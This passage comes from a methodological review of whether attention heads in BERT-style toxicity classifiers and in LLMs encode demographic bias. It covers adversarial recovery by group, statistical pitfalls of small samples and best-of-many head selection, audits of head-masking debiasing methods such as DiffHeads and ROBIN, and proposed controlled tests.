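BERT's reported recoveries of 49.7 points for Black people and 57.5 points for white people are within the predicted range. Toxic shares of about 25% and 17%, respectively, would produce those figures. Borkan and colleagues' table omits both groups, but anyone can calculate their toxic shares from the public dataset. If the true shares are far from 25% and 17%, another factor, such as unequal attack success, must also affect recovery.

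The toxic share matters much less on ToxiGen, where suppression corrects some toxic and some harmless texts. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a dataset of ToxiGen posts relabeled by people, gives toxic shares from 33.3% for posts about Jewish people to 48.1% for posts about Black people. A difference of that size would change the expected recovery by only about 3 points in BERT and 2 in RoBERTa, and in opposite directions, because BERT recovers more of the harmless texts and RoBERTa more of the toxic ones. The toxic share therefore can't explain why Native Americans come first in both models.

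### Small groups and the best of 144 heads

The two ToxiGen pools have 717 and 674 texts across 13 groups, or about 55 and 52 per group on average. In a group of 55 texts, a recovery rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and a rate of 9.8% means about five corrected texts.

Comparing the highest and lowest of 13 groups exaggerates the differences further. If every group had 55 texts and a true recovery of 24%, BERT's overall figure on balanced ToxiGen texts, chance alone would typically separate the highest and lowest groups by about 19 points, and by more than 27 points only about one time in 20. The reported gap between Native Americans and Chinese people is over 30 points, so part of it is probably real, but the evidence is not strong because groups of unequal size would produce a wider spread by chance.

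Even a real difference in recovery between groups might have little to do with the two heads chosen. Zeroing other pairs of heads would show whether recovery is highest for Native Americans regardless of which pair is zeroed.

On Jigsaw, the small groups have the highest recoveries. For BERT, the predicted recovery can't exceed 73.9 points, even for a group with no toxic comments, but the actual recoveries for Buddhists, Hindus and people with an intellectual disability are all higher. A recovery of 18 out of 20, for example, would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%, so a group of that size could reach 90% by chance even if suppression worked no better for it than for other harmless comments.

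Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tried all 144 heads on each group and reported the best, which tends to inflate the September 2025 figures for women and Muslims. For example, if 20 heads would each correct 25% of a group's attacked texts in the long run, each head's result on a sample of 55 texts would typically be off by about 6 points. If those errors were independent, the best of the 20 heads would appear to correct about 36%. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because all the heads are tested on the same texts and their errors are correlated.

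How much this affected the reported gains depends on group size, which the September version does not give. Its test data and filter imply about 11,750 attacked ToxiGen texts, or roughly 900 per group. If the comparison used all of them, chance would add only a few points, and the gap of more than 21 points between women and Muslims would mostly remain. If the groups were as small as those in the revised version, chance could explain a good part of the gap.

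Switching off the best head for each group would not be a usable defence, even if chance played no part in the results. An operator would have to know which group a comment mentions before deciding which head to switch off, and many comments mention several. The revised version avoids both problems by switching off the same heads for every group.

### Measuring attack success by group

Attacks may succeed more often on text about some demographic groups than others. *HateBench* (2025), a benchmark for hate speech detectors, found that attacks tend to replace negative words and words for identity groups with synonyms. A group whose name has many near-synonyms may give the attacker more words to try, and a classifier that relies heavily on one group's name may be easier to fool by changing that name.

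To test whether attacks affect some groups more than others, researchers would attack texts that the intact classifier labels correctly and report the success rate for each group and label, with a confidence interval. To test whether suppression helps some groups more than others, they would run a new attack on the classifier with the heads suppressed and compare each group's accuracy under attack with and without suppression. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, reports results in a similar way for unaltered text. It scores classifiers on Civil Comments by their lowest true positive or true negative rate across eight identity groups.

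Measuring an attack's success rate with a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 385 texts per group and label when the rate is near 50%. The ToxiGen demographic set has about 72 texts per group before any split by label, which is far too few. Civil Comments is large enough for many groups. Based on Borkan and colleagues' counts, it has about 3,100 toxic comments that mention homosexuality, 530 that mention transgender people and 290 that mention heterosexuality. BERT detects perhaps 59% of toxic comments before any attack, which would leave about 170 to attack in the smallest of these sets and give a margin of 7 or 8 points.

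Twenty-four groups and two labels would give 48 rates, so about two of the 95% intervals would miss the true value by chance. Repeating the attack on a new random sample would show which differences recur. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) does this for attacks on three hate speech detectors, but for hateful texts as a whole rather than for each group.

People would also have to check the altered texts, since replacing the name of a group can change whom a comment is about. In *HateBench*, annotators checked whether 30 texts per attack were still hateful and targeted the same group. Between 71.4% and 100% passed for each attack, except one that paraphrased whole texts. If more texts fail this check for one group than for another, the attack gap will be wrong unless researchers remove the failed texts.

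Suppression can harm groups unequally even if it lowers toxic recall by the same amount for all of them, so the comparison should include the recall lost on unaltered comments. Turning off two heads lowers RoBERTa's toxic recall on Jigsaw from an estimated 63% to 21%. At those rates, RoBERTa would catch about 17 toxic comments instead of 50 per 1,000 comments overall. Per 1,000 comments that mention homosexuality, it would catch about 60 instead of 178, so it would miss 118 more abusive comments about a group that already receives much abuse.

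Measuring only the gaps in error rates between groups would not reveal this loss of toxic recall. A classifier that never flags anything satisfies equalized odds because its error rates are the same for every group. Suppression could likewise narrow the error gap on harmless comments by making the classifier flag fewer of them. Any claim that a defence closes a gap therefore needs to include toxic recall for each group.

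## Whether a head can be said to encode bias against a group

In the September 2025 version of their paper, Furniturewala and Zubiaga also write that demographic bias is "structurally encoded" in the model and that their method can trace the components responsible. Their evidence is a set of heatmaps showing how zeroing each head changes accuracy on attacked text for each group. Some layers were vulnerable to some degree for every group (layers 0 and 3 on ToxiGen, layers 3 to 6 on Jigsaw). But on ToxiGen, most heads in layer 9 were vulnerable only for statements about Asian and Mexican people, and head L10H7 stood out on Jigsaw for comments about bisexual people.

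The revised version also has heatmaps by group. There, Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that content about disability passes through different circuits in human-written and machine-written text. Recovery differed sharply between the two datasets, but the classifiers also differed because they were fine-tuned separately, so the same sentence could pass through different heads in each classifier. To test whether the origin of the text matters, one would have to give a single classifier both kinds of text about disability, with the same proportion of toxic examples in each.

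### Three meanings of encoding bias

The claim that a head encodes bias against Mexicans could mean three things. The first is that the head's output changes when a sentence names Mexicans instead of Canadians. The second is that switching the head off changes how often the classifier is wrong about texts that mention Mexicans. The third, the only one that is bias in the ordinary sense, is that the head pushes a sentence about Mexicans closer to the wrong label than the same sentence about Canadians.

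Unequal treatment can be written as a difference between logits. Let $x_{i,g}$ be sentence $i$ with group $g$ named, and $x_{i,k}$ the same sentence with group $k$ named instead. The classifier's average gap, and the part of it that depends on head $h$, are

$$G(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[z(x_{i,g}) - z(x_{i,k})\bigr], \qquad C_h = G(f) - G(f_h)$$

where $f_h$ is the classifier with the head's output replaced. On harmless sentences, a positive gap means that the classifier is readier to flag those about group $g$. On toxic sentences, a negative gap means that abuse of group $g$ gets through more easily.

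A head can affect one group's errors even if it treats all groups equally. Suppose a head adds −1.0 to the logit of every comment, and an attack has left toxic comments about group A at −0.5 and toxic comments about group B at −2.0. Zeroing the head raises these logits to +0.5 and −1.0, which corrects all the comments about A and none of those about B. The head would look vulnerable only for group A in a heatmap, although it contributes the same amount to both groups. This constant contribution cancels out in the gap $G(f)$.

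Conversely, a head that adds 0.8 to the logits of harmless sentences about one group treats that group unequally, but if those logits only rise from −4.0 to −3.2, no label changes and the heatmap stays blank.

A head's response to the group proves even less, because later layers may not use it. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports a similar case in language models solving short problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, a first-layer head appeared to signal whether to add or subtract clock times. Ablating it damaged the answers, and restoring its output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. But copying its output from an addition problem into a matched subtraction problem raised the log-probability of the addition problem's answer by 1.209, while a control that copied between problems with the same operation produced a rise of 1.338. The head was carrying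 general context from one problem to the other rather than information specific to addition.

The September heatmaps measure only effects on errors in attacked text. Furniturewala and Zubiaga infer from them that layer 9 may operate specifically on information about Asian and Mexican people, which is a claim about what the layer responds to. They then infer that the model encodes bias, which is a claim that it treats groups unequally. Neither inference follows, because the results for each group come from different texts, which can differ in more than the group they mention.

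Some of the patterns in the heatmaps could also be due to chance. With 144 heads, there are 1,872 combinations of head and group on ToxiGen and 3,456 on Jigsaw. If noise made one combination in a hundred stand out, that would be about 19 on ToxiGen and 35 on Jigsaw, and L10H7 could easily be one of them. Noise in single heads is less likely to explain why most of layer 9 stands out for the same two groups, but heads tested on the same texts have correlated errors. If many attacked statements about these groups lie just past the decision boundary, and disturbances in layer 9 tend to shift logits in the direction that corrects them, most heads in the layer would look vulnerable.

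### Removing heads to make language models fairer

Research on fairness in language models has ranked attention heads in a similar way for several years. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, scored each head by the change in measured bias when they removed it:

$$z_{\text{bias}}(h) = \text{bias}(f) - \text{bias}(f_h)$$

The researchers measured bias by giving the model openings such as "I'm a gay father", letting it continue, and comparing the toxicity of the continuations across groups. They protected the heads that mattered most for predicting text (about 30% of all heads in five of six models) and removed the heads that contributed most to bias among the rest. Gender bias fell by between 8% and 39.5%. In GPT-2, one head increased all five kinds of bias measured, and many others increased two or three, so a head that contributes to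 bias need not be specific to any group.

Because heads interact, *Attention Pruning* (Dasu, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) searched over combinations of heads to prune, using small networks trained to predict each combination's effect. This reduced gender bias by up to 40%.

Both studies measured toxicity with a BERT classifier, and Dasu and colleagues' classifier was trained on Jigsaw comments. Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that such a classifier may be biased. If it gives text containing words like "gay" toxicity scores that are too high, removing heads could lower the measured bias just by making the language model repeat those words less often. These bias scores therefore aren't independent evidence about the heads of a toxicity classifier.

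Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, looked for heads that are active in biased answers. Their method, DiffHeads, asks a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with an instruction to think step by step. Another language model judges each answer. Choosing one of the groups generally counts as unfair, and refusing to choose counts as fair. DiffHeads then scores each head by how strongly its output points in the direction of the answer:

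$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\bigl[\mathrm{head}_h(r)\cdot \bar{v}\,\bigr]_+^2$$

Here $R$ is the set of tokens in the answer, $\bar{v}$ is a reference vector computed from the answer, and the bracket turns negative values into zero. The method selects heads that score high on unfair answers but not on fair ones and sets them to zero.

For direct answers to single questions, the intervention lowered the unfairness rate from 57.93% to 28.47% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 31.73% to 10.80% in Qwen2.5-7B. Masking random heads raised Llama's rate to 68.07% and lowered Qwen's slightly. The intervention also reduced Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58.75% to 52.10%.

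### Removing part of a head

Zeroing a head discards everything it does. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, tried to remove only the part related to gender. The method, ROBIN, starts from pairs of sentences that are identical except that "he" replaces "she" or the reverse. Jahan ranks heads by how sensitive the model's loss on these sentences is to their attention weights, then records how each selected head's output changes when the pronoun changes. The four directions in which it changes most form the rows of a matrix $V_h$. When the model runs, ROBIN subtracts the part of the head's output that lies along them:

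$$o_h' = o_h - V_h^{\top}V_h\,o_h$$

In BERT, this leaves 60 of the head's 64 dimensions untouched.

The main measure is the gap on WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two professions. For each pair, Jahan takes the absolute difference between the probabilities the model gives to the two pronoun forms, then averages these differences on a scale from 0 to 100. Applying ROBIN to 20 heads cut BERT's gap from 45.97 to 19.14, while its language-modelling loss barely changed, from 12.11 to 11.98. Zeroing the 20 heads with the largest average gradients gave a similar gap of 20.73 but raised the loss to 13.43. In GPT-2, ROBIN raised the loss from 71.35 to 75.59, while zeroing raised it to 96.31. The rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads, so the difference comes mostly from how Jahan altered the heads rather than which heads were altered.

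This result matters for L9H5 and L6H1 because both are crucial and vulnerable on Jigsaw. If the attack and ordinary toxicity depend on different directions, removing a few directions might preserve more toxic recall than zeroing the whole head.

ROBIN's effect on bias is less certain. Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the gap. Removing the directions that distinguish "he" from "she" should shrink a gap measured on the same kind of pair. A second benchmark, StereoSet, measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with 50% meaning no preference. StereoSet scores changed inconsistently across models and categories. BERT's overall score rose from 54.75% to 55.75%, slightly further from neutral. Jahan does not claim a causal explanation and calls for separate data at each stage.

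### Alam's audit of DiffHeads

The studies above judge a choice of heads mainly by whether a bias score improves after the intervention. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (November 2026), Alam asks whether the score used to select the heads measures bias. Alam rebuilt the DiffHeads procedure on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 60 questions to find heads and 80 others to test them. A set of rules labelled an answer unfair if it chose a group and fair if it declined to choose. These labels matched Alam's own blind labels on 86.7% of 120 sampled answers.

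DiffHeads starts from the observation that models give unfair answers more often when they answer directly than when they reason step by step, which was easy to reproduce. Qwen gave unfair answers 80.0% of the time when answering directly and 22.5% when reasoning step by step, and Llama's rates were 77.8% and 16.7%.

Alam then ranked the heads again by comparing long answers with short ones, regardless of fairness. The two rankings were strongly negatively correlated (−0.950 on Qwen and −0.768 on Llama), and nine of Qwen's top ten "bias heads" were among the ten most strongly associated with short answers. A natural explanation is that an answer like "Men" is short, while a refusal usually includes reasons. Four further checks also suggested that DiffHeads had found heads associated with short answers rather than with bias.

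That explanation was wrong too. In the original data, unfair answers were nearly always short and fair ones long, so no correlation could separate length from fairness. To separate them, Alam added two prompts, one asking the model to choose and explain in detail and one asking for a single short sentence. Alam then scored the same ten selected Qwen heads on the new answers.

| Prompt | Answers with a label | Correlation of head score with length | Correlation of head score with unfair label |
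|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 60 | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Think step by step | 40 | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Explain in detail | 60 | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | +0.725 |

Across all the answers, the correlation with length was still −0.758. Within individual prompts, it was sometimes negative, sometimes positive and sometimes absent. Among the one-sentence answers, length explained no more than 1% of the variation in the score. Alam predicted before the experiment that the heads would follow length and reports that half of the predictions failed.

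Which of the four prompts the model received was the best predictor of the score, explaining 64% of the variation, compared with 52% for length and the fairness label together. Alam can't say which property of the prompts was responsible, because their wording, format and instruction position all changed at once.

The label correlates with the score within each prompt, but this may only reflect mentions of a group in the answer. Under the labeling rules, an answer is unfair only if it names a group, and short refusals, such as "not determined by gender", rarely do. In the one-sentence answers, the unfair label and the presence of a group's name agreed in 59 of 60 cases, a correlation of 0.95. A head that responds to the word "men" in the answer would therefore get the same score as a head that produces prejudice against women, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish the two.

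### What happened when Alam switched the heads off

Alam next zeroed the selected heads and counted how many of the 80 test answers changed from unfair to fair and from fair to unfair. Han and colleagues do not specify which layer the reference vector $\bar{v}$ comes from, so Alam tried both the final layer and the head's own layer. The two choices selected largely different heads. The last two columns are for the opposite set, the heads that score high on fair answers but not on unfair ones.

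| Model and layer of the reference vector | Bias heads off: became fair | Bias heads off: became unfair | Opposite set off: became fair | Opposite set off: became unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 1 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen, own layer | 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Llama, own layer | 3 | 11 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama, final layer | Excluded | Excluded | 0 | 16 |

No usable set of heads reduced unfairness. In the excluded case, the unfairness rate fell by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the answers had become impossible to classify, many more than before. In an earlier analysis, Alam had counted such answers as "not unfair", which made damage to the model look like an improvement.

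The opposite set serves as a positive control, a test in which the method should detect an effect. Zeroing it repeatedly turned refusals into choices, and only one answer in the whole experiment changed from a choice to a refusal. The procedure could therefore detect an effect of ten heads with 80 questions, so it is less likely that the supposed bias heads failed only because the experiment was too small. In one of the Qwen selections, however, zeroing the supposed bias heads removed refusals just as zeroing the opposite set did. The score may pick out heads involved in refusing, whichever set of answers it is computed from.

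Alam also zeroed ten random sets of heads for each model, each with the same number of heads per layer as the selected set. Among the sets that did not produce too many unclassifiable answers, the unfairness rate ranged from 64.1% to 100% on Qwen (76.2% when intact) and from 60.3% to 88.6% on Llama (70.8% when intact). A comparison with only one random set could therefore make almost any selection look good or bad, depending on the set drawn.

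The audit used compressed versions of both models and far fewer questions than the 2,516 in the original study. Some details of DiffHeads are ambiguous, and a different interpretation of them might yield heads that work. Alam's results don't explain why Han and colleagues saw unfairness fall by half, and Alam does not conclude that attention heads contain no bias.

Studies also disagree about where biased heads are located. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier studies that found them in the last four layers of GPT-2, the last third of GPT-J and Llama, and the last layer of BERT. Alam found no concentration in late layers, and in seven of eight combinations of model, reference vector and labelling rule, the heads were earlier than chance would predict. The late position of layer 9 and L10H7 in BERT is therefore weak evidence that they are biased.

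### What carries over to classifiers

Answer length, refusals and unclassifiable answers caused a lot of trouble in the audit. They aren't direct problems for a BERT toxicity classifier, because it generates no answer and its test labels come from the dataset, not from a judgement of its output.

The confusion between group and prompt also applies here, almost literally for ToxiGen. GPT-3 generated its statements from different prompts for each group, so the statements about Mexican people share topics and phrasing as well as the word "Mexican". A head that seems specific to those statements could be responding to any of these features, and we can't tell which by comparing one group's statements with another's.

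Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) provide a better-controlled example in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify photographs of people by occupation. It labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. They chose four of 384 heads whose outputs aligned with descriptions of gender, and replaced each head's output with its average. Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly the predicted occupation depends on gender (0 means not at all), fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose by 0.42%. Doing the same to ten random sets of heads from the same layers did not produce the same reduction.

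That is reasonable evidence that these heads carry some gender bias, but they account for only about 5% of it by this measure, and Yasser and colleagues tuned the selection thresholds on their test images. The same method gave weaker and less consistent results for age. The researchers also found that neutralizing a head could shift the bias towards another group instead of removing it, so they recommend the technique only for diagnosis.

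### A test for the toxicity claim

A test of whether L10H7 or the heads in layer 9 are biased should begin with the intact classifier. Researchers would write harmless and toxic sentences, make a version of each sentence for every group, and calculate $G(f)$ separately for the two labels. If there is no gap for either label, the classifier has no overall bias for the heads to explain, although two heads could still have opposite biases that cancel. People would have to check these sentences too, since a remark about crossing the border reads differently when it is about Mexicans.

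The original claim is about attacked text, so the pairs need to be attacked too. An edit optimized for one sentence will usually disrupt the classification of that sentence more than that of its partner. To balance this, researchers could optimize the edit for the sentence about Mexicans in half the pairs and for its partner in the other half, then make the same word change in both sentences of each pair.

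They would then replace the output of each head with its average and calculate $C_h$. Damage that makes all the logits more alike would also shrink the gap, so they could divide the gap by the average difference between the logits of toxic and harmless sentences. If the gap is 0.8 and the difference is 4.0, the ratio is 0.2. Halving every logit reduces the gap to 0.4 and the difference to 2.0, so the ratio stays at 0.2.

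Patching gives a more direct test. Researchers would copy the head's output from the sentence about Canadians into the run on the same sentence about Mexicans. If the head causes the gap, the logit should move towards its value for the sentence about Canadians. As a control, they would copy the head's output from a different sentence about Mexicans, as in Quirke's experiment. If that moves the logit just as much, the effect does not depend on the group.

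L10H7 shares its layer with 11 other heads, few enough to test them all. Even if it had the largest effect of the 12 on the gap for bisexual people, that would happen by chance one time in 12. Comparing a selected set with ten random sets, as both Alam and Yasser and colleagues did, has about the same limit, since the selected set would beat all ten by chance one time in 11. The claim that L10H7 matters only for bisexual people also needs a direct comparison with its effect on the gaps for other groups, because a visible effect for one group and a fainter one for 23 others may be just noise.

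A positive control would show whether the test can find a biased head. Researchers could copy the classifier, freeze everything except one head, and train that head on harmless sentences about one group with the label "toxic". Once the copy shows a clear gap between groups, the test should identify that head. If it doesn't, a negative result for L10H7 would be weak evidence that the head is unbiased.

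Finally, researchers would fine-tune BERT again with several random seeds and repeat the search on new sentences. Quirke trained a small model from three seeds, and only one run developed a compact internal state that could switch the operation. Biased heads may also form with only some seeds. The computation is manageable, since 200 harmless and 200 toxic sentences for each of 13 groups make 5,200 texts, about half as many as Furniturewala and Zubiaga used to find the crucial heads of each classifier.

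If L10H7 kept its effect across seeds, a developer could try removing the directions that distinguish the groups, as ROBIN does, and then measure the gaps for every other group. If the gap stayed the same but a different head produced it with each seed, a list of biased heads would be out of date after every retraining. Kennedy and colleagues' penalty on identity terms would then be more practical, because it acts during training and does not require knowing which head produces the gap.
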